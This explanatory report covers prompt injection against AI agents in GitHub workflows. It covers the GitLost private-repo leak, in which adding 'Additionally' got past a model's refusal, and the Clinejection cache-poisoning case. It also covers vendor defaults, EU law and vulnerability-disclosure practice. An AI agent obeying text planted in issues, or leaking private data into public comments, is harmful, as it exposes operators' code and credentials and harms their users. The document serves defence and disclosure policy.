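Assigning an issue in a public repository started the workflow. The agent read the issue's title and text, and could comment on it. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from the public repository and another from a private one, and posted the contents of both in a public comment.

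GitHub had built guardrails to prevent this, but Levi tried different wordings until he found that adding "Additionally" led the model to answer instead of refusing.

The operator had granted the access that made the leak possible. The token GitHub creates for a workflow run normally covers only the workflow's own repository, so somebody has to supply a broader credential for an agent to read the rest of an organisation's private code. The operator had also let the agent read text from the public and reply in public. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code, and removing that access would have stopped the attack whatever text the issue contained.

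GitHub's product let the operator combine these permissions and let text from a private repository pass into a public comment. By Levi's account, the model's refusal was the last barrier, and adding one word got past it. A fixed rule against posting publicly after reading a private repository would have blocked the leak without relying on the model's judgement.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames both an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, which seems about right. GitHub's guidance already told operators to grant as few permissions as possible. It also recommends passing an agent's output through separate jobs that hold the write access, but this doesn't prevent a leak if the operator allows comments and a comment contains private text.

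Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented the problem. Operators therefore had only the general advice about permissions, and could easily have read it without realising that a public issue could expose a private repository.

Levi calls the flaw critical and the attacker "unauthenticated", although opening an issue requires a GitHub account. The evidence he links to is in a repository under Noma's name, so the organisation that leaked its files was probably set up for testing. The case shows that GitHub's product permitted this setup, but not how many organisations use one like it.

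### Defaults and official examples

Vendors who hold operators responsible assume that operators make deliberate choices. Many people start from an example instead, and the vendor wrote the example.

Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code Security Review begin with a workflow to copy, which runs on every pull request. The warning to review only trusted pull requests appears below the workflow, and the setting that would enforce it is not in the workflow file. Anthropic's original announcement, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, promoted the action as "automatically analyzing every pull request when it's opened".

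GitHub's rule on forks makes this example safer than it looks. But under the same rule, outsiders' pull requests normally get no review, so a maintainer who expected one for every pull request may switch to the more permissive trigger that makes the attack possible.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues lets anyone trigger the agent and doesn't restrict its tools, according to the inventory in *GitInject*. Both attacks that the researchers tried on it failed against all three Claude models, so the protection came from the models rather than the configuration. Cline's example let anyone who could comment on an issue call the agent, and a request that looked like a routine diagnostic got the agent to list the owner's private repositories.

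A flawed example can affect many projects. In September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention claude-code-action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's action and 1,600 that mention Google's. This count is looser than Wang and colleagues', and it doesn't show how many of the files started from an official example.

A fairer rule would assign responsibility to whoever made the dangerous choice. An operator who overrides a safe default, or who gives an agent a credential for private repositories, should answer for that. If the danger is already in the vendor's default or published example, the vendor should correct it and try to warn the people who copied it. Some cases will still be hard to settle. For example, OpenAI turned off its own guard for the issue labeller, and almost anyone who builds an issue labeller will do the same. A vendor that promotes such a use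 can't treat the setting that the use requires as an unusual decision by the operator.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The law may also place duties on vendors that they can't pass on to operators through documentation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", a category that includes most commercial software. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

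These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements begin on 11 December 2027.

Article 14 would not have required a report about GitLost or Comment and Control, even if the researchers had found them after that date. It applies only when reliable evidence shows that someone has maliciously exploited the flaw, and the Act's preamble excludes vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing. It therefore offers little help to anyone who wants a public advisory for every confirmed flaw.

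A project's internal workflow is probably not part of a product as the Act defines it. The Act covers software that a manufacturer supplies to others, along with any remote processing the software depends on. A workflow that labels issues, for example, runs inside the project's own repository, and the software works without it. People who download the source code may get a copy of the workflow file, but it does nothing for them unless they set it up in their own repository. A workflow file that a company publishes as a template for its customers could be part of a product.

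An attack through an internal workflow can still create a duty to report. Article 14 also covers severe incidents that affect a product's security, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. The preamble's example is an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to deliver updates. In the Cline compromise, which began with an agent that sorted issues, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on 17 February 2026. If this had happened seven months later, a company that sells such a tool in the EU would probably have had to report it.

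Many maintainers would have no such duty. The Act leaves out free software that nobody supplies as part of a business, and it places lighter obligations on foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects. An action from Anthropic or Google is more likely to count as a product, because people install it to use a model that the company charges for. Whether a documented but dangerous option would count as a vulnerability is less clear. The Act's definition covers any weakness in a product that a threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include such an option, but a vendor could argue that the weakness is in the operator's settings.

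That reply may become harder to defend in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to ship products with secure defaults and assess the risks of foreseeable as well as intended use. Anthropic could still say that it intends its security reviewer for trusted pull requests. But its own example runs the action on every pull request, so it could hardly call use on untrusted ones unforeseeable.

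## The case for one repair that covers everyone

GitHub corrected its issue-summary template in late February 2026. Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows in other repositories that still used the old version, which pasted the model's answer into a command line. More than 100 workflows had also adopted Google's flawed example for sorting issues, or a close variant, though only 31 of the confirmed flaws involve Google's action.

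A researcher who reports copies of the same flaw one at a time writes nearly the same message dozens of times, and each successful report fixes only one file. People who hold the third view conclude that these flaws shouldn't be handled one repository at a time. Some want the vendor or platform to change a default so that every project gets the repair at once. Others want a shared coordinator to take one report to every supplier with the same weakness.

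### Where the flaws cluster

GitHub's ai-inference is involved in 393 of the 496 flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed, far more than its popularity would suggest, since over six times as many workflows call Anthropic's claude-code-action. The last column of this table divides the study's count of flaws by its count of workflows:

| Action | Can it restrict who starts it? | Workflows that call it | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per 100 workflows |
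|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3 |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 9 |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 13 |
| ai-inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49 |

The two actions with a built-in control have the lowest rates, as supporters of safer defaults would expect. But the missing control can't fully explain the differences in rates, because five other actions with at least 100 workflows each also lack one. Together, those five appear in 888 workflows and account for at most 13 flaws.

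How people use an action evidently matters too. In most of the ai-inference workflows that maintainers repaired after the researchers reported them, the model summarised or sorted issues and a script then used its output. GitHub's template did this unsafely, and the 93 copies of it account for roughly a quarter of the flaws linked to ai-inference.

This concentration makes a central repair easier, because one company publishes the action and the template and also runs the platform.

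### Guards that maintainers don't have to write

A product is secure by default if it is safe when the user changes nothing and choosing the risky option takes a deliberate step. The best evidence for applying this principle to agents comes from the workflows that TaintAWI did not flag.

Before accounting for guards, TaintAWI finds 881 workflows in which outside text can reach an agent or a script. A working guard blocks the path in 362 of them. The action supplied a guard in 335 workflows and the workflow file contained one in 56, and 29 had both. So only about 6% of the maintainers' files contained a guard, while the actions protected six times as many workflows.

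The likely reason is that a workflow file contains a guard only if somebody recognised the danger and wrote a condition against it. A maintainer who has never heard of prompt injection still gets the action's guard if it is on by default. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 335 maintainers left the default alone.

Few vendors offer such a guard. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions in the study let an operator control who may call them. That figure slightly overstates the gap, since 301 of the actions do not use a language model and only 292 have the inputs and outputs that this kind of attack requires. But even if all 21 are among those 292, they make up only 7% of them. Among the ten most widely used actions, only claude-code-action and codex-action have the control.

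Google's run-gemini-cli originally had no default check on who could start it. When Wang and colleagues reported the flaw in its example workflow, they also said the tool needed one. Google fixed the example and added the concern to its security guidelines. Better guidelines are welcome, but they leave the work to operators, and these figures suggest that operators seldom do it.

### Three changes to the design of an action

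Wang and colleagues ask action developers for three things, including a caller check like the one in codex-action, which blocks strangers unless an operator explicitly turns it off. The check works no matter how easily the model can be manipulated, because it keeps strangers' text from reaching the model through that route.

They also want actions to take trusted instructions and outside text through separate inputs. The vendor could then mark the outside text as data or strip hidden characters from it, and maintainers wouldn't need to know how. But the model would still read both inputs and could obey the outside text, as it can even when the prompt warns against it. This is probably the weakest of the three changes when used alone.

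The remaining proposal is to restrict what the action can return, for example to labels from a fixed list. An outsider who fools the labeller could then get the wrong label applied to an issue, but not an invented one. The restriction has to cover every part of the output that a script relies on. Google's flawed example checked the labels but not the issue number.

Restricted outputs suit ai-inference best, since an attacker can do damage there only through the model's answer. But they don't suit tasks such as summarizing, where the answer has to be free text. GitHub's corrected template handles this by passing the answer to the script as a variable, which the shell treats as data.

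### What stricter defaults would break

One objection to a caller check is that many of these workflows exist to serve strangers. In 429 of the 496 confirmed flaws, the outsider's text arrives in the title or body of an issue. If GitHub added a strict caller check to ai-inference, it would close most of the routes that start there but also end automatic summaries and labels for the people who file most bug reports. Some maintainers would learn of the change only when their automation stopped.

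A vendor can limit the disruption by putting the stricter default into a new major version and leaving the old one alone, but then the repair misses the flawed workflows that already exist. GitHub's old summary template called ai-inference by the movable tag "v1", so GitHub could reach most of the copies by pointing that tag at a stricter release. The change would work because it wouldn't need anyone's consent, but for the same reason it would break things. I think nobody has found a way around this trade-off, and it is a stronger objection than vendors usually make it sound.

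Repairing the script would be less disruptive. The corrected summary template still posts summaries, including for issues opened by strangers. GitHub could in principle go further and refuse to run any workflow that pastes a model's answer directly into a command. Maintainers would then have to edit a line or two, but they could keep the feature.

Operators can also switch a guard off, as OpenAI did for its own labeller, but this seems to be the exception. The two widely used actions with a caller control account for 27 confirmed flaws, while an action's guard protected 335 workflows. The comparison is rough because some of the 335 may call one of the 19 less common actions that also have a control.

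Operators who relax the guard have agents that read strangers' text, so they need the other protections most. OpenAI's labeller still has two of them, the restriction on administrator rights and a read-only token. Several separate defaults are therefore safer than a single switch that turns off every protection.

### A coordinator for flaws that suppliers share

Changing a product's default covers only that product's users. Guan had to report Comment and Control to three companies separately, and none of them had an obvious reason to tell the others. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, had already called for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. It also predicted that AI agents would widen the gap.

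*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper with 34 authors from AI research, security, law and policy, sets out the most detailed plan. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The plan starts from the premise that flaws in AI are often "transferable", so an attack on one system is likely to work on similar ones, but people who find a flaw typically tell only one developer or nobody.

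The paper proposes a standard flaw report that lists the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also include how often the bad output appears. This would help with prompt injection, because one successful attempt doesn't show whether the attack works every time or one time in fifty.

It also proposes a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary security testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* recommends protecting researchers from account bans too. For configuration flaws, a developer's promise solves only part of the problem, because it can't authorise anyone to attack a maintainer's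 live repository. Researchers can avoid that risk by testing on a private copy, as Daelman did.

Finally, the paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help with a repair, including model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. The public would learn of a flaw after a delay.

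Some of the paper's supporters have a commercial interest in it. Longpre and Appel recommend reporting platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and both companies had co-authors on the paper. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets endorse the plan and cite HackerOne's bounty programmes as a model. Their endorsement is weak evidence that the plan would work, though their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

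### FLARE-AI

The main result so far is a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared twelve existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let reporters stay anonymous. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems too.

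Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a machine-readable report, suggests recipients and lets the reporter choose among them.

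Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

The tool also does less than the coordination centre in the 2025 plan, since it delivers reports but doesn't negotiate embargoes or chase suppliers. By default it doesn't store the reports either, partly because Longpre and colleagues thought a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. As a result, FLARE-AI can't detect when ten people report the same mistake, so a recipient has to link the reports.

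It is also hard to know whom to notify about a flaw in a copied workflow file. FLARE-AI can route a report to the developer of the model that the reporter names, but no list of recipients includes a maintainer who copied a template two years ago. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later versions to address flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, for instance through dependence on another company's service.

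### CERT/CC and the Cloud Security Alliance

CERT/CC already does much of what the proposed centre would do. It belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which set up a response team for AI security incidents in 2023. According to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosure. CERT/CC's specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected suppliers. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project for the institute, says a reporter who finds a problem in one system isn't checking whether other suppliers' systems share it. CERT/CC can check this, assign CVE IDs and publish notes that cover several suppliers.

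CERT/CC's note *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (March 2026) warned that outside text could lead MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, to run an attacker's commands. CERT/CC had obtained neither a patch nor a statement from the vendor. It could warn users by publishing the note, but it couldn't compel a repair. The flaw was in the framework's code, which makes it an easier case than a poor choice of settings.

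The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, plans a CNA dedicated to agentic AI. Its *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reported in April that the CVE Program had authorised the alliance as a CNA, but so far only for vulnerabilities in its own software tools. The alliance's foundation for AI security is working with existing CNAs towards coordination for flaws specific to agents, but the announcement gives no date for a wider scope. In the same month, an official at the US cybersecurity agency, which funds the CVE Program, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

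Another coordinator could make matters worse, because twelve reporting systems already confuse people. FLARE-AI has a fair answer to this concern, since it feeds reports into existing channels, including VINCE. A separate CNA for agentic AI is harder to justify while CERT/CC can already assign CVE IDs across suppliers. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* also suggests using existing systems. Its list of challenges began with a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC has since concluded that many of the same problems arise in AI systems. A new CNA would be useful if it accepted flaws that the others turn away, such as a dangerous but documented setting or a widely copied workflow file.

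The largest group of known flaws is the 93 copies of GitHub's old template. A finder who wants them repaired needs GitHub to act and can ask it directly, without a coordinator.

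## Do maintainers answer reports and fix the flaw?

The owners of most flawed workflow files could repair them in a few minutes, but they first have to receive a report, read it and believe it. Wang and colleagues have the best figures on how often this happens with AI agents, because they tried to report the flaws TaintAWI found and counted the results.

### From 496 flaws to 26 answers

| Stage | Flaws | What happened to the rest |
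|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by hand | 496 | |
| Not reported before | 343 | Other people had already reported 153, and nobody had fixed them |
| Chosen for disclosure first | 187 | 156 were in repositories with no stars and no successful workflow run |
| Formally reported | 85 | 102 had no private reporting channel |
| Answered | 26 | 59 brought no answer |
| Accepted or fixed | 24 | Maintainers had only acknowledged 2 |

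The 153 older reports can't establish a repair rate, though they seem to show a very poor one. TaintAWI analysed workflow files as they stood when the researchers collected them, so it missed any flaw that a maintainer had already fixed after receiving a report.

Wang and colleagues gave priority to repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity) or one successful workflow run, a sensible way to avoid abandoned experiments. Still, 102 of the 187 flaws were in projects with no private way to report them. The researchers withheld the technical details of these flaws and asked the maintainers to add a security policy or open a private channel. They reported the other 85 through GitHub's private form, by email or by another route the project specified.

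The 26 answers amount to 31% of the 85 formal reports, or 14% of the 187 flaws the researchers set out to disclose. The 31% rate is a fairer measure of how maintainers treat private reports, but the 14% rate matters more to users, since a flaw is equally dangerous whether the maintainer ignored the report or never got one.

Even the 31% may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 102 projects opened a channel when asked. If some did and then replied to a full report, the 26 includes their replies without the 85 including their flaws.

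A missing reply is hard to interpret. The maintainer may have abandoned the project, missed the message, read it and decided that the agent could do no harm, or just needed more time. The paper gives no dates for the reports, so it is unclear how long maintainers had to respond. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the software industry's usual convention as allowing 90 days before the finder publishes. A maintainer may also have fixed the file without replying. The reporter can check for that more easily than with most software, because the current workflow file is public.

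### Who answered

The 26 answers came from 23 repositories, ranging from OpenAI's Codex, with more than 75,000 stars, to a commit-message tool with none. Nine had over 1,000 stars, among them OWASP's guide to testing mobile app security, the medical imaging tool nnU-Net and the firmware for Meshtastic radios. Eleven had fewer than 20 stars, and the median was 81.

Small projects evidently do answer. Whether they answer as often as large ones is unknown, because the paper lists only the repositories that replied.

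Maintainers had fixed 21 of the 26 flaws and accepted three more. OpenAI and Google had only acknowledged theirs, according to the paper's list, although Google later changed its example workflow. The paper reports a total of more than 130,000 stars for the accepted and fixed cases, but that includes both companies' repositories. Without them, the total is about 57,000.

About four in five reports that got an answer therefore also got a fix. This is not very surprising, because a maintainer can often fix a workflow by changing a few lines or deleting the file. Reporters have more trouble getting an answer than getting a fix once a maintainer has answered.

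### Which comparisons are fair

The largest set of figures on open-source disclosure comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search other people's projects for vulnerabilities. Nearly all the published examples are ordinary code flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for an earlier date, so it is possible to see how they changed over about five months:

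| Reports | Sent | Answered | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, workflow flaws | 85 | 26 (31%) | 21 (25%) |
| Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 1,451 (91%) | 97 (6%) |
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 3,635 (71%) | 629 (12%) |

Anthropic chose widely used projects, and some of their maintainers had asked it to send findings. Wang and colleagues wrote to anyone with a flawed file and at least one star or one successful run. Because the recipients differed, comparing the two efforts doesn't show that people who write workflows are far more likely to ignore a report.

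The repair rates aren't directly comparable either. A memory error in a cryptography library needs a careful patch, and many of Anthropic's reports were recent. Anthropic also counts a patch even if the maintainer never replied, whereas the 21 workflow repairs all came from maintainers who did. The one contrast that probably holds despite these differences is that workflow maintainers who reply tend to fix the flaw, while many maintainers who acknowledge a code flaw have yet to fix it.

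The fall in Anthropic's answer rate from 91% to 71% also calls for some caution. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November update removed many duplicate findings and some withdrawn ones, which lowered the totals for reports and acknowledgements.

Two studies of MCP servers, the programs that connect AI agents to tools, cover maintainers who are more like the people who run agentic workflows. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes 68 advisories that its researchers produced in about ten weeks. Most of the servers' authors were individual developers, and many had no security contact. Some fixed the flaw within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned their repositories though the servers were still running. The researchers had not yet calculated response rates because several embargoes were still in force, but the responses seem to vary much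 as they did for Wang and colleagues.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 flaws. Maintainers responded to all but three (6%), and 33 (62%) got what the study calls high-priority mitigation. Repairs took 37 days on average. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when data collection ended.

That 6% isn't comparable to the 69% of formal workflow reports that went unanswered, because the MCP study measures time from the first public report and so omits private reports that maintainers ignored and nobody published. The 37-day figure is more useful to a reporter deciding how long to wait, although it concerns program code, and a workflow file should take less time.

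High-severity flaws probably take longer to fix than the two-week average Anthropic gave in May. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the average left out the slower repairs.

### How many projects can receive a private report

More than 180,000 repositories had turned on GitHub's private reporting form in 2023, according to GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023). By May 2026 the number had passed 1.7 million, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026).

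This would still be below 1% of the "hundreds of millions of public repositories" that GitHub cites, according to SecurityBrief. But most public repositories interest only their owners, so the share is a poor guide to projects that people depend on. It also leaves out projects that take reports in other ways. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) examined 679 projects and found that email was still the main route.

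Wang and colleagues found that about 45% of projects could be reached privately. Their figure is a better guide for agentic workflows because it counts any private channel and covers projects that had a flaw to report and showed some sign of activity.

### Overloaded maintainers

Maintainers of well-known projects have a good reason for answering slowly. GitHub's private reporting form received about 550 reports a week in January 2026 and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send findings more slowly.

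At curl, a networking tool built into billions of devices, the share of security reports that proved correct fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). People were submitting flaws that language models had made up. The maintainers tried submission forms, ways of detecting AI-written text and checks on reporters' reputations, but none worked well enough. In January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

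The reports have since improved. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, note that the share of curl's reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 16% by April, and that its maintainer described the problem in October as "high volume, high quality". This improvement also makes more work for maintainers with limited time, because somebody has to write and release a patch for a correct report, rather than just reject it.

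Liu and colleagues also analysed 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects. The share with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers confirmed a growing share of these reports, but they took about one fewer action on bugs discovered by AI than on comparable reports. Someone who uses an AI tool to find a flawed workflow may therefore get less attention from maintainers, even when the finding is correct.

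This flood of reports may explain some of the 59 unanswered workflow reports, but for projects with only a handful of stars, it is more likely that nobody was checking. The projects that Liu and colleagues studied had a median of 50,500 stars, while the repositories that answered Wang and colleagues had a median of 81. If the 3,000 weekly reports were spread evenly over the 1.7 million repositories with the private form, each repository would get one about every eleven years. They are certainly not spread evenly, and a project with a handful of stars may never have had a security report before.

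### The Cline case

Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations, had a private reporting form and a published security address. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes what happened when he used them.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. They turned off the action's limit on who could trigger the agent, so anyone with a GitHub account could do it by opening an issue. They let Claude run commands, edit files and use the web. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt.

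The job's token had few permissions, and the only secret the job could read directly was the key for Anthropic's models. The greater danger came from GitHub's cache, where workflows store files to save time on later runs. Workflows on a repository's main branch share this cache, so an outsider who took control of Claude could plant altered files that Cline's nightly release workflow would later load. That workflow held the tokens for publishing Cline, which were meant for test versions but could also publish normal releases.

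Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran his commands every time. He then tried to tell Cline:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private form and by email |
| 8 January | He emails a Cline developer; another researcher has already asked the team on Discord |
| 18 January | He sends a direct message to Cline's chief executive |
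| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 7 February | He emails the security address again and gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | He publishes; Cline removes the workflows the same day and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials; he passes this on |
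| 11 February | Cline answers that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline missed the report, which left its workflow vulnerable for 39 days after it could have known about the danger. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and promised to handle reports faster.

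Cline also failed to cancel the stolen credential. While replacing its tokens on 9 February, it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which people install the command-line tool, so the exposed token still worked. Cline still missed the mistake when Khan warned it on 10 February, and replied that every earlier token was invalid.

Cline could probably have prevented the tampered release by either fixing the workflow sooner or cancelling the right token. The first signs of an intruder date from 31 January, so a fix in the first weeks of the year would have come before anyone exploited the flaw. If Cline had cancelled the right token on 9 February, the thief would have had no working token to publish with on 17 February.

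The release did little damage. Its only addition was a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. The release was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, rates the severity as low. That rating is fair for what the release did, but whoever held the token could just as easily have added something that stole passwords.

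The suspicious failures began more than a week before Khan published, which suggests that his publication did not cause the attack. But the wait was risky for another reason. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent analysis, reports that the attacker came across Khan's publicly visible test of the flaw before he had announced anything. If so, the private report protected nobody, because Cline wasn't reading it and the attacker had found the same information elsewhere. Khan says only that the issue-sorting workflow was the most obvious way in. A reporter can avoid this danger by testing in a private repository.

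Khan published after 39 days, well short of the conventional 90. Waiting another seven weeks would have been hard to defend, because Khan had already tried to make contact five times, the flaw put millions of users at risk, and there were signs that somebody was already exploiting it. Publication also gave users the chance to turn off automatic updates.

The case also shows a weakness in the statistics. On 11 February, a study like TaintAWI's would have counted Cline as a maintainer who had answered and fixed the flaw. The workflow was gone, but the stolen token was still valid. When a workflow has been open to the public for months, replacing the secrets that the agent could have leaked is half of the repair. Wang and colleagues list 21 repairs without recording whether the maintainers replaced those secrets.

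### Repairs within days

Google fixed the issue-sorting workflow in its Gemini CLI repository within four days of the PromptPwnd report. Pillar Security describes another attack on issue sorting in the same repository, which Google patched two days after the report. Pillar had found the same vulnerable workflow in at least eight other Google repositories. Reporting to a large company is easier in such cases because one security team can handle all the repositories, so the researcher doesn't have to find a maintainer for each one, as they would with independent projects.

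The fastest documented repair was to a workflow that didn't run an AI agent. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes a flaw in a public repository of the data company Snowflake, where a workflow copied each new issue into Jira, the company's internal system for tracking work. On 18 June 2026, Snowflake accepted a change partly written by GitHub's Copilot Autofix. The change replaced safe handling of the issue's title with code that pasted it directly into a script, so anyone could run commands by opening an issue with a suitable title.

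The workflow contained a condition meant to exclude a certain bot, but it checked a field that exists only for pull requests, so for issues it excluded no one. A maintainer reading the file quickly could easily have thought the condition protected the workflow.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the flaw five days later with an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. The agent obtained a Jira credential that gave access to Snowflake's engineering, compliance and bug bounty records. Wiz reported this on 23 June through Snowflake's disclosure programme on HackerOne. Snowflake restored the safe version on the same day and replaced the credential. It also checked its access logs and found that only Wiz had used the credential while the flaw was open.

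The repair in this case is a fair comparison, since the faulty lines were in a workflow file and strangers could reach them by opening an issue. The case is less useful for judging how a company would respond to a report of prompt injection, because pasting a stranger's text into a script is widely recognized as a bug and Wiz didn't have to argue about who was responsible.

Google and Snowflake both had staff assigned to read security reports. The reporters had run the attack and could show what leaked, so there was little reason to doubt that the flaw was real. Each company could fix its own file without waiting for users to install anything.

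Cline also had nearly all of this, but nobody was reading the reports. Khan had tested the first step and written up the rest, and Cline removed the workflow within a day once it took notice. A reporting form and a contact address are therefore not enough, and a project that can't check them regularly should at least name a person who will.

These quick cases are a small sample, skewed toward fast repairs. Security companies like to publish successes, and Google and Snowflake have far more staff than a volunteer project, so the cases can't show how quickly companies usually fix flaws. They do show how fast a repair can be when the report reaches the right person, and they make a long embargo for a one-file flaw look unnecessary.

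### When there is no private channel

A reporter who finds no security policy and no private form should first look for an email address, which maintainers often leave in their profile or in the package registry. If that fails, the reporter can follow GitHub's advice and ask for a contact in a public issue.

If a researcher known for work on AI agents asks a project for a private contact, an attacker can guess which file to read, even if the request gives no details. It is safer to ask for a security policy in general terms, without mentioning workflows. Such a request is unlikely to stand out. In *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) sampled 711 issues about SECURITY.md, the file in which projects explain how to report flaws, and found that 79.5% were requests to add it.

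Making the maintainer's task easy also helps. According to GitHub, a maintainer can switch on its private form by ticking one checkbox, so the request can say where to find the checkbox. Kanaji and colleagues found that the median time to close was two days shorter for issues containing links. This is only a correlation, but adding a link takes little effort.

Posting the full details in a public issue is a bad substitute for a private report. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) looked at 118 advisories that included a demonstration of the attack. In 21 of them, the demonstration came from a public issue, and the affected projects were vulnerable for an average of 368 days. The data are from 2023 and earlier, and the times varied widely, but the results do not support the idea that publicity reliably forces a quick fix. Cline reacted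 within hours because it was a company with millions of users and a reputation to lose.

Once a reporting channel is open, the report should show that the attack works. Liu and colleagues found that bug reports had more than twice the odds of being valid when AI had helped reproduce the problem, but using AI to write the text made no difference. Reporters still have to check AI-generated demonstrations, because maintainers rejected 24% of them, compared with 5% of others. Liu and colleagues followed their own advice when they reported 53 bugs found by AI, and maintainers confirmed 37 of the 39 they had judged.

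If nobody replies, the reporter can recheck the workflow file after a few weeks, in case the maintainer has quietly fixed the flaw. If the flaw could do little damage, such as applying wrong labels, the reporter can reasonably offer the fix as an ordinary pull request, even though an attentive reader might work out the reason for it. For a serious flaw in a project with many users, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may know another way to reach the owner. If that fails too, the users need a warning, as Cline's users did.

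Disclosure is most awkward when a project is abandoned and has hardly any users. Its workflow may still run whenever someone opens an issue, and it may still hold a working API key that the owner pays for. Naming the project publicly would mainly help attackers, so it is better to keep trying to reach the owner.

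## Can a prompt or a workflow file receive a CVE ID?

A workflow file can receive a CVE ID. On 12 May 2026, GitHub published a CVE record for the workflow that sorts issues in the repository of nnU-Net, a medical imaging tool. Wang and colleagues, who had reported the flaw, also list a CVE ID for a workflow in xtuner, a toolkit for training language models.

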